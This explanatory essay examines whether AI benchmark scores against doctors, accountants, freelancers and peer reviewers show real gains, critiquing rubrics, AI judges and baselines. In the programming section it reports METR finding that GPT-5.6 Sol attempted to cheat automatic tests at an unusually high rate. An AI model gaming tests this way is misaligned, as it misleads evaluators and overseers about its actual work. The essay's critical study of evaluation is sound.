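|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 (98%) | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 (59%) | 10 |
| Attending physicians (fully trained) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 9 |
| Residents (in specialist training) | 16 of 72 (22%) | 8 |

Counting only perfect scores makes the gap look larger than it is, because an answer that scores 9 out of 10 counts the same as one that scores 2. The typical attending physician scored 9.

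The model also scored near the maximum on R-IDEA, losing points on only two answers, so the scale can't measure whether a newer model reasons better. The maximum score doesn't explain why the doctors scored lower, because most of their answers fell below it. If anything, it may hide part of the model's lead on whatever R-IDEA measures.

A bigger problem is that a good score may not mean the same for a model as for a doctor. A trainee who writes a clear argument for one diagnosis and against three others has probably thought about all four. A doctor who leaves out the alternatives may have considered them without writing them down. Language models are very good at producing well-organised explanations, including for wrong answers.

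In the earlier study, GPT-4 had the highest median R-IDEA score, but its diagnostic accuracy was about the same as the doctors', and Mitchell reports that its answers contained incorrect reasoning significantly more often than the residents' did. A hospital choosing between GPT-4 and a resident on R-IDEA scores alone would have missed both findings.

The score gives some information about a model's diagnostic accuracy. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) applied an adapted version to 17 models and found a correlation of 0.56 between their average scores and their diagnostic accuracy. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. One model, GPT-OSS 120B, averaged 8.9 out of 10 for reasoning but got 56.4% of the diagnoses right, below the median.

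Brodeur and colleagues also measured the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones a doctor must consider early, that appeared in the first list for each case. This measure is more closely related to patient safety than a score for the write-up. The model's median was 92%, not significantly higher than that of GPT-4 or either group of doctors.

### Where 89% against 34% comes from

The most quoted result is on management, or deciding what to do next for a patient. On five cases, o1-preview had a median score of 89%. Doctors who could use reference works and the internet scored 34%, doctors who could also use GPT-4 scored 41%, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%.

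The doctors' scores come from a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. For each case, five experts agreed on a rubric that was as thorough as possible and gave points for every answer they considered reasonable. Goh and colleagues warn that a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail. The doctors' 34% therefore doesn't mean they got two-thirds of their decisions wrong. The doctors also had only an hour for up to five cases, and those without GPT-4 spent an average of 11.5 minutes on each.

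The Substack writer allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that most of this rubric adds points for each correct item and deducts none for useless ones. One question, on investigating unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, the same as asking about food insecurity.

Suppose a doctor names seven well-chosen steps worth a point each and so earns 7 of the rubric's 19 points, or 37%. A model that names 30 steps, 17 of them on the rubric, earns 89%, even if the other 13 would only waste the patient's time and money. In a real clinic, a doctor who ordered everything would cause delays, false alarms and perhaps injuries.

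Goh and colleagues didn't penalise wrong answers, and they acknowledged that the doctors with GPT-4 might have scored better partly because AI answers tend to be longer. They also had no evidence from outside their own study that the rubric was valid.

allenlimd gives another example, from a separate experiment in which two doctors rated the model's test plans from 0 to 2. For a patient with Crohn's disease, o1-preview listed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and still got a 1 for "helpful". The example is a little unfair on the biopsy, because the model recommended it only if other findings suggested leukaemia. But the length of the list cost it nothing.

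Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, however. GPT-4 also tends to write long answers, but it scored only 42% on the same cases, 47 points below o1-preview. Different doctors graded the two models, so more generous grading may explain part of that difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. On published diagnostic puzzles, o1-preview also did better than doctors when only the first diagnosis counted, so a long list couldn't have helped. So o1-preview probably knew more about managing these patients than GPT-4 did. It is much harder to tell how much better it was than the doctors, and a test that limited the number of steps would allow a fairer comparison.

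### Diagnosing real emergency patients

The strongest experiment used the records of 76 patients who came to a Boston emergency department and were then admitted. Two attending physicians and o1, the full version of o1-preview, each read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses at each of three stages, with more information each time. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which lists came from an AI.

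The graders had also worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the full record, including later visits. The table shows how often a list contained that diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

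This is a much better test than the management rubric. The doctors and the model worked on the same patients, the graders didn't know who had written each list, and nobody could raise their score by listing 30 conditions. The score also depends on what the patient turned out to have, rather than on how well someone explained a guess.

allenlimd argues that the model's advantage shrinks as information accumulates and has gone by admission. That is true for the first physician, who was only two patients behind at that stage. The second was still nine behind, although neither difference was statistically significant. Nor did the gap shrink steadily. Measured against the two doctors' average, o1's lead was 14.5 points at triage, 15.1 after the examination and 7.2 on admission.

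The later stages also didn't test AI working without doctors, because by then the records contained the treating doctors' notes, including their assessment and plan. Both o1 and the two physicians could build on the judgement of someone who had examined the patient.

The human baseline was only two physicians, both internists rather than emergency specialists. An emergency doctor might have done better at triage. But as Brodeur and colleagues point out, emergency doctors often care less about naming the disease than about who needs treatment first and who can go home. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield said the paper doesn't analyze which patients the model got wrong. An average of 67% could hide poor performance on a group such as the elderly.

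The remaining experiments gave mixed results. On six older diagnostic cases, o1-preview scored 97% and doctors 74%, but with so few cases the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. The estimated lead was 20 points, with an uncertainty range of roughly zero to 41. This is weak evidence for the conclusion allenlimd draws from it, that the advantage is small or absent when a test measures focused judgement.

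In another experiment, the model and 553 clinicians estimated the chance that a patient had a disease. The model was far more accurate than the clinicians on breast cancer. After a positive test, the correct range was 3% to 9%, and the clinicians' median answer was 50% while the model's was 2.8%. But both greatly overestimated the chance of a urinary tract infection after a positive test. The correct figure was at most 8.3%, while the clinicians' answer was 80% and the model's was 90%.

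Based on the evidence from Boston, o1 was probably at least as good as a typical internist at suggesting diagnoses from a written record. The newer models that have replaced it are probably better. Adam Rodman, one of the paper's senior authors, said in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) that the result holds for real clinical data but doesn't mean "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care".

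### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft researchers had reported an even larger gap in 2025, in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The player reads a short description of the patient, asks questions and orders tests, each with a price, and then names a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors with different roles, such as proposing diagnoses or watching the cost.

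At its most accurate setting, MAI-DxO got 85.5% of the cases right. The 21 practising doctors who tried the exercise averaged about 20%. At a cheaper setting, MAI-DxO got 80% right, and its tests cost about a fifth less than the doctors' tests.

The exercise avoids one weakness of the management rubric, because ordering every test is expensive and the player has to commit to an answer. Its weak point is the human baseline. The doctors were generalists, and the journal chooses cases unusual enough to interest specialists. The doctors also had to work without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI. In practice, a family doctor with a baffling patient would look things up and then refer the patient.

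In the trial by Goh and colleagues, even the doctors without GPT-4 could use reference works and the internet. If Microsoft had allowed the same, its doctors would probably have scored well above 20%, though a search engine seems unlikely to have closed a gap of 65 points. The system is very likely better at these puzzles than a generalist working from memory, but the result is much weaker evidence of how it compares with a hospital team.

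### PrIME-LLM and the area of a pentagon

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, by a different group in the same year as the *Science* paper, reached a much gloomier conclusion. The researchers tested 21 models on 29 standard cases and measured their accuracy in five categories: differential diagnosis, choice of tests, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous questions. They plotted the five accuracies on a radar chart, where each category has its own axis from the centre, and joined the points. The PrIME-LLM score is the area of the resulting five-sided shape, as a share of the largest possible area.

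The shape consists of five triangles that meet at the centre, and the area of each triangle depends on the product of two neighbouring accuracies. The score is therefore

S = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁)/5

where r₁ to r₅ are the accuracies on the five axes, from 0 to 1. A model that gets 0.9 on every axis scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One that gets 0.8 on every axis scores 0.64.

The models scored from 64% to 78%, which would correspond to accuracies of 80% to 88% if each model were equally accurate on all five axes. A reader who takes the scores for ordinary marks will think that even the best model got more than a fifth of the answers wrong. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, explains in *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that the score uses area to expose models that are strong on one axis and weak on another. That is a sensible aim, but the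 formula also lowers the score of a balanced model. Taking the square root of the area would fix this, since a model with 0.9 on every axis would then score 0.9.

The order of the axes also affects the score. Suppose a model scores 1 in three areas and 0.5 in the other two, for an average of 0.8. If the two weak areas are next to each other on the chart, the model gets 0.65. If a strong area separates them, the same model gets 0.60.

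The bleak headline is based mostly on another figure. Mass General Brigham reports that every model found the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the information, but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The chart can't be showing this failure rate, because a model with an accuracy of 0.2 on the differential diagnosis axis would have a PrIME-LLM score of only 0.68 even if it were perfect on the other four, and the best models scored 0.78. The most likely explanation is that the failure rate counts any incomplete or partly wrong list as a failure, while the chart gives partial credit.

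A strict standard can be useful, because an incomplete list may lead a doctor to skip an important test. But medical students graded the models' answers, and the announcement gives no score for doctors. Without one, an 80% failure rate doesn't show that models are worse than doctors at this task. In the Boston experiment, a list passed if it contained something very close to the right diagnosis. When given the least information, o1 passed two-thirds of the time and did better than both physicians.

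### An audit of medical rubrics

Developers now often use a language model to apply a rubric that doctors wrote, because grading thousands of answers by hand is expensive. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined how much the wording of these rubrics affects the scores. Their main example was HealthBench Professional, which has 525 medical conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians.

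Some criteria bundle several requirements and give full points either if an answer includes "at least one of the following" or only if it includes "all of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split each bundle into separate criteria, divided its points equally among them, and had the same model regrade the same answers.

Suppose a bundle of three items is worth 6 points, and splitting it makes each item worth 2. If the bundle required "at least one" item, an answer with one item drops from 6 points to 2. If it required "all" three, an answer with two items rises from 0 points to 4. Splitting should therefore lower scores on "at least one" bundles and raise them on "all" bundles. If the grader had just become stricter or more lenient, both would have moved in the same direction.

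Splitting the bundles changed scores as predicted. In conversations with an "at least one" bundle, it lowered the average score by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on which models answered and graded. In conversations with an "all" bundle, it raised scores by 18.9 points. The changes were smaller across the whole benchmark because most conversations had no bundles. When every bundle was split and the same model graded all the answers, average scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points.

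The six models ranked in the same order under both graders. When Dixit and Hosseini added a seventh, two models that were only 0.3 points apart swapped places under one grader. On a mental health benchmark, splitting mostly raised scores instead, because many of the bundles were penalties, but the ranking didn't change. So a developer choosing among models can probably trust the order, but shouldn't read much into a score of 54% rather than 51%.

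That reassurance may not extend to comparisons with doctors, because the audit didn't include any doctors. Language models probably answer in similar ways, so a change in the rubric affects them all about equally. A doctor who recommends one suitable antibiotic gets full marks on a criterion that asks for "at least one of the following". When that criterion is split into three, one for each antibiotic, the doctor gets a third of the points, while a model that mentions all three still gets full marks.

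Dixit and Hosseini recommend splitting bundled requirements into separate items. This is good advice when a patient needs everything in the bundle. When one option is enough, separate items would reward listing several, the same fault critics found in the management rubric. Dixit and Hosseini accept that "at least one" may be exactly what the physician meant, and that clinicians would have to decide which version is better.

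### AI support in Kenyan clinics

None of these rubrics measures whether patients get better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether an AI assistant improved patients' outcomes in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use either the ordinary electronic record or the same record with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The assistant read what the officer typed and made recommendations, which the officer could ignore. The researchers followed the officers' patients for 14 days.

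An expert panel reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis, a comprehensive note and an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with the AI assistant. For example, if half of the notes written without it were comprehensive, about 63% would be comprehensive with it.

The main outcome was treatment failure, which experts judged from a set of possible events. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI support (2.2%) and in 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with AI support and 401 without it.

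The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* accurately reports better decisions in its headline and unchanged outcomes just below. An earlier study at the same network of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with a nearly identical tool. The trial found no clear sign of a similar fall in treatment failures, which someone might have predicted from those figures.

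The trial doesn't rule out a benefit to patients from the assistant. About 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, so there was little room for improvement. The estimates are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting modest effects on rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Two weeks may also be too short for the benefits of a better diagnosis to appear.

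Some of the improvement may have been confined to the notes. The researchers found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or in the treatment of high blood pressure, although these comparisons involved far fewer patients. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases, but the officers followed it fully in only about 20%.

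A trial of clinicians using an AI assistant tests something different from a comparison of doctors with AI. The assistant helps a patient only if its advice is right, the clinician notices and accepts it, and the change in treatment makes a difference. Rubric studies of AI alone test only whether the advice is right.

Even in a simulated case, doctors using an AI system can score much lower than the system does alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier trial of diagnostic reasoning in which GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors with it 76% and doctors without it 74%, so access to it hardly helped. In the management trial, by contrast, doctors with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. Xing suggested to the Science Media Centre that they may have been deferring to it. That is possible, but the diagnostic trial shows that doctors don't always defer, and equal scores can arise in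 other ways.

The Kenyan result doesn't contradict the one from Boston. The Kenyan clinics used an older and weaker model than o1, their patients mostly had common illnesses, and a person made every decision. Any drop in treatment failures would have come from the officers and the software together, so the trial couldn't have shown how well the software would treat patients on its own.

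## Accounting and other professional work graded against experts

Researchers in the Kenyan trial could count treatment failures, but most office work has no outcome as easy to track. Evaluators usually give AI systems and professionals the same assignment, then have experts or another AI grade the finished spreadsheets, reports or designs. The results vary widely. In 2026 one model got a perfect score on a set of accounting tasks, while the best result on a collection of freelance projects was about 21%.

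### Twelve accountants against Claude Opus 5

The company Mercor hired 12 accountants to do four tasks each, as Barton (2026) describes in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*. All were certified public accountants, with an average of five and a half years' experience, though Mercor calls them junior. The tasks simulated a month-end close, when a company checks and finalises its accounts for the month. The accountants searched the simulated company's files for the right numbers, did the calculations and handed in a table of results, which Mercor scored against a rubric. They worked without AI, colleagues or any previous knowledge of the company.

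The accountants averaged about 37%, with scores ranging from 0% to about 90%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts. It finished each in under 10 minutes, while most human attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the model's perfect scores left no room for improvement.

The four tasks were simplified versions of tasks from Mercor's APEX-Accounting benchmark, shorter and more clearly defined than the originals. The full tasks require an AI to reconcile conflicting records and carry its conclusions through several steps, for example into a correct journal entry (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*). An AI judge grades the work on an average of 13.7 criteria per task and agrees with expert graders 97% of the time.

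Models do much worse on the full tasks. In July 2026 the best model met 56.4% of the criteria, and no model solved more than 2.6% of the tasks in all eight attempts. The top score on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page has since reached 71.5%, although the page now lists 100 tasks instead of the original 160. The simplification therefore seems to have removed much of what models still get wrong.

The accountants could score 37% without getting most of their work wrong. The task writers had added details that were easy to miss and built on one another, so one overlooked number could make many later answers wrong. Suppose a task has ten figures, each calculated from the one before. Someone who gets each step right 80% of the time will get only about 36% of the figures right on average, because every mistake carries forward. Raising accuracy per step by 19 points, to 99%, raises the average score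 by 59 points, to 95%.

That is partly fair, because a wrong number spreads through real accounts too. But in a company, a colleague or manager would often catch the error. The task authors had expected an average of 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one, so Mercor doesn't seem to have recruited unusually weak accountants.

Opus 5 was very probably better than these accountants at this kind of task. The gap is too big to be luck, and even the best human score was below the model's worst. How far the result extends is less certain, because the 20 attempts covered only four tasks. A model that could master only half of all such tasks would still have a 1 in 16 chance of mastering all four. Barton also points out that the study tested what models do best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and left out work like talking to clients.

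Mercor reports that Opus 5 cost $0.21 per rubric criterion met and an accountant cost $10.35, or 49 times as much. Much of that ratio comes from the accountants' low scores. If they had met every criterion in the same time, the ratio would have been about 18. Neither ratio includes the time needed to check the model's work.

Mercor makes its money by hiring experts to help train and test AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. The company benefits if AI developers believe they need harder tests and more expert data, and both its July and October results could encourage that belief. This is a reason to want an independent replication, though Mercor was open about the study's limits.

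AI looks much weaker on related work in *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark from a competitor, Surge AI. It gives AI agents tax assignments with messy records and incomplete instructions, and the best model passed 10.8% of the time. An attempt must meet at least 95% of the criteria to pass, so one that meets 90% gets no credit. In one task, a client asked whether to sell her home in October 2026 or January 2027. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly said that both dates would qualify for a tax break, but in five attempts it never warned her that she could lose the break if the sale was delayed past August 2027. Claude Opus 5.5 warned her every time. Surge AI gives no score for human tax advisers, who might also find 95% hard to reach.

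### GDPval and the choice between two deliverables

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and each task comes with a deliverable made by a human, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck.

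For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human deliverable with an AI's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took them over an hour on average. The main score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. It did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout. OpenAI's GPT-5 did better on accuracy but won or tied only about 39% of the time, so a customer who cares mainly about correct numbers might have preferred the lower-scoring model. The experts could sometimes guess which deliverable came from an AI, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

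Scores then rose quickly. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, cite 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties. Because ties count in the AI's favour, parity is above 50%. Two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each score 57%, which is still well below 74%. The latest official score, which OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 in 2026, is 84.9%.

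Artificial Analysis (2026) has since run GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks. But its version of the test ranks models against one another, so it doesn't show how often a newer model would beat a professional.

GDPval gives the AI everything it needs in one set of instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Finding out what the client wants can be a large part of office work.

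### The Remote Labor Index and the reasonable client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, took its tasks from the freelance market instead. Its 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients, include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data visualisations. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

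Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's. The AI's work passes if a majority judge that it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics and found that some work met the listed criteria but still looked unprofessional.

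In October 2025 the best AI agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Those six were mostly cheap, worth a total of $1,720 out of the collection's $143,991, so Manus would have scored 1.2% if projects had been weighted by price. Many of the agents' failures were basic. Nearly 18% of AI deliverables had corrupted files or similar technical faults, and about 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes.

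Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. In the latest results from Scale Labs, Claude Opus 5.5 is first at 21.25% (51 projects) and GPT-6 Astra is second at 20.83% (50 projects), so the two models are practically tied.

Better working conditions explain some of this rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By the time of Fable 5's test, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI to criticise drafts. But better conditions can't explain all of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after its testers extended the time limit and added software.

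Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, so the figure doesn't show whether the evaluators agreed on which few projects deserved to pass. No real client decided whether to pay for the AI's work, so the automation rate is still a judgement, though it is closer to a buyer's decision than a count of criteria is.

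### Why the same model scores 85% and 6%

The difference between the two benchmarks doesn't come from testing different models. GPT models have taken both tests, although not always with identical settings.

| Model | GDPval, wins or ties | Remote Labor Index, automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The grading rules may not explain the gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores. In GDPval an AI only has to match or beat the human's deliverable, while in the Remote Labor Index it must also satisfy a client. But GDPval is harsher in one respect, because usable work loses if the human's is better. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-examine GPT-5's losses, the experts called only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. Counting the rest as successes would have raised GPT-5's score from 39% to roughly 82% and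 widened the gap.

Task length probably explains little of the gap. GDPval's tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, while the freelance projects take 29, and models do worse on GDPval's longer tasks. But within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on long projects than on short ones.

The kind of work matters more. GDPval tasks mostly require text, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well. According to Brand and Burnham, the Remote Labor Index is weighted towards multimedia because its organisers chose projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening. An agent may have to build a 3D model, animate it and check that nothing looks wrong, all in software designed for people. In early results, agents did best on sound editing, simple images, reports and code for charts, which supports this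 explanation.

Neither score is a good estimate of how much professional work AI can do. GDPval leaves out jobs that depend on conversations or unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that need teamwork or contact with the client and, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, work whose results take a long time to judge. It also includes relatively few of the writing and programming tasks at which AI is strongest. The GDPval score is more relevant to a company that wants a market report, and the Remote Labor Index score is more relevant to one that wants an animated advertisement.

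### When software does the grading

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. The Center adjusted the judge until its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and people passed 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

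In one of GPT-5.5's projects, a client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge that looks only at the picture will miss the problem, and AI agents are still poor at opening and inspecting files in design software.

Programming has a similar problem, because benchmarks usually score code by running automatic tests. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared such tests with human review of the same code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers read the code that had passed and found none of it ready to use as is. It often lacked proper tests or documentation, or fell short of the project's standards. They estimated that the average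 fix would take about 26 minutes, much less than writing the code from scratch.

That model is now very old, and the study was small. In March 2026, METR did a larger comparison in which maintainers of open-source projects reviewed code from a range of newer models. They would have rejected about half of the code that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that maintainers also reject some good human code. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was smaller than in the earlier study.

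Models can also pass tests by cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and counted its cheating attempts. They detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model they had tested with the same setup. A human reviewer who reads the code is more likely to notice cheating than a program that checks only whether the tests pass.

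### Peer reviews by Claude Opus 4.8

A Harvard study used both AI and human judges to compare peer reviews, the reports in which outside experts assess a research manuscript. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study, a November 2026 working paper by Gary King and Steven Worthington. They collected 134 reviews of 124 manuscripts from a Harvard service that pays experts well for careful feedback. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. These reviews are a much stronger human baseline than the rushed, unpaid reviews that many journals receive.

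Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts twice, once with the instructions the human reviewers had received and once with a specially written prompt and internet access. King and Worthington used GPT-5.5 as the AI judge so that no model graded a system from its own developer. The judge compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if the judge preferred it both times. In a later check, the judge could also read the manuscript. It preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs and never chose the human one in both orders.

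Three former editors of leading journals compared 10 randomly chosen pairs of reviews without knowing who had written which. They too preferred the AI's reviews in a large majority of their 30 judgements.

The editors' judgement is stronger evidence than GPT-5.5's, even though they judged far fewer pairs. Editors have spent years using reviews to decide what to publish, so they know which criticisms help. GPT-5.5 might favour a style that language models share, such as long, orderly lists of points. Showing the reviews in both orders prevents a bias towards whichever comes first, but not a preference for a style. The AI judge for freelance work ranked models well but still greatly exaggerated the newest models' success, so a result of 132 out of 134 may also exaggerate how much better the AI reviews were.

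The editors' sample is small, however. Even if the AI had won all 10 pairs, its true win rate could plausibly be as low as 70%. Three editors reading the same 10 pairs also provide less information than 30 judgements on separate pairs would. Dolan cites contrary evidence from a 2026 study of 119 manuscripts at the journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. But in another study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

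King and Worthington also report that the AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Authors can waste weeks answering a mistaken criticism, so this lower rate, together with the editors' preference, makes a real gain in the quality of feedback likely. Comparing the reviews alone can't show whether authors who receive AI reviews go on to write better papers.

### Do flat productivity figures show that the scores are artifacts?

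Barton notes that AI seems to have added little, if anything, to productivity growth in American statistics, and calls this a "trillion-dollar paradox". It seems strange if AI now matches professionals on so much work. The lack of a clear productivity gain suggests that the high scores are metric artifacts only if a real gain would already be visible in the national figures.

GDPval's own data suggest that it might not be. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, but someone still had to check its work and redo what wasn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the total time per task as

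T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where

- M is the model's working time, about 4.5 minutes;
- R is the time an expert needs to review the result, 109 minutes;
- H is the time an expert needs to do the task alone, 404 minutes;
- w is the share of the model's deliverables that are good enough, 0.39 for GPT-5.

This gives 360 minutes, so the expert is only 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it. If the expert lets the model try repeatedly before taking over, the figure rises to 1.39. With a w of 0.85, close to GPT-5.5's score, and the same review time, a single attempt would make the expert 2.3 times as fast. Even a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing its work would still take almost two hours. These estimates somewhat understate the benefit of AI, since they ignore the time someone would spend checking a human's work. They also leave out the damage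 from a disastrous mistake that nobody catches.

Most jobs also include a lot of work unlike the graded tasks. Suppose tasks like the graded ones take up 30% of an occupation's working time and AI makes them 1.39 times as fast. Workers who use it save about 8% of their time. If a quarter of them use it, the occupation saves 2%. If occupations like this make up a quarter of the economy, national productivity rises by about half a percent in total. Spread over two years, that would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth.

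Slow adoption greatly reduces the gain in this example, which would be about 2% if all the workers used AI instead of a quarter of them. Companies may have good reasons to wait, such as confidentiality or the need to retrain staff. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or even decades to spread through the economy, because businesses had to change their procedures as well as buy the technology. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Computers were already doing useful calculations by then, but American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s.

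The statistics can also lag. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, so a company that spends a year training staff and reorganising its work may look less productive before it looks more productive. If an accountant uses the time saved to check the books more carefully but charges the client the same fee, the improvement may never appear as extra output. Official figures also come out after a delay, and statisticians often revise them.

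Changes may appear sooner in particular markets. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. The study suggests that clients are changing what they buy, but bigger projects don't necessarily mean more output per hour, and both companies have an interest in showing that AI creates work.

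Flat productivity figures are good evidence that AI has not yet taken over most professional work, but weak evidence against the benchmark scores. Even if every graded gain were real, review time, limited use of AI and work the tests don't cover could keep the figures nearly flat.

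## Checks that separate a real gain from a metric artifact

National productivity figures can't show whether a particular high score reflects better work, so readers have to examine the score itself. They can recompute a total from published tables in an afternoon, while testing a score against outcomes may take a year-long trial. But only the outcome test can show on its own whether the score reflects better work.

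### Test the score against the outcome

Medical researchers have the most experience with this check because drug trials often use surrogate endpoints, which stand in for outcomes that are slow or expensive to observe. For example, a trial might measure blood pressure instead of heart attacks.

The best-known failure involved irregular heartbeats. Patients who had many of them after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing them with drugs would reduce deaths. Researchers tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose irregular beats a drug suppressed to keep taking it or to take a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that 56 of 730 patients on two of the drugs died within about ten months (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). That is about 46 extra deaths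 per 1,000 patients, in a group chosen because the drugs had improved the surrogate.

In the same year, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* restates his criteria as four conditions:

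- the treatment affects the outcome;
- the treatment affects the surrogate;
- the outcome depends on the surrogate;
- among patients with the same surrogate result, the outcome doesn't depend on the treatment.

CAST's drugs failed the fourth condition, because patients whose heartbeats looked equally healthy had very different chances of survival. The condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where T is the outcome, S is the surrogate, Z is the treatment, and P(T | S) is the probability of the outcome given the surrogate.

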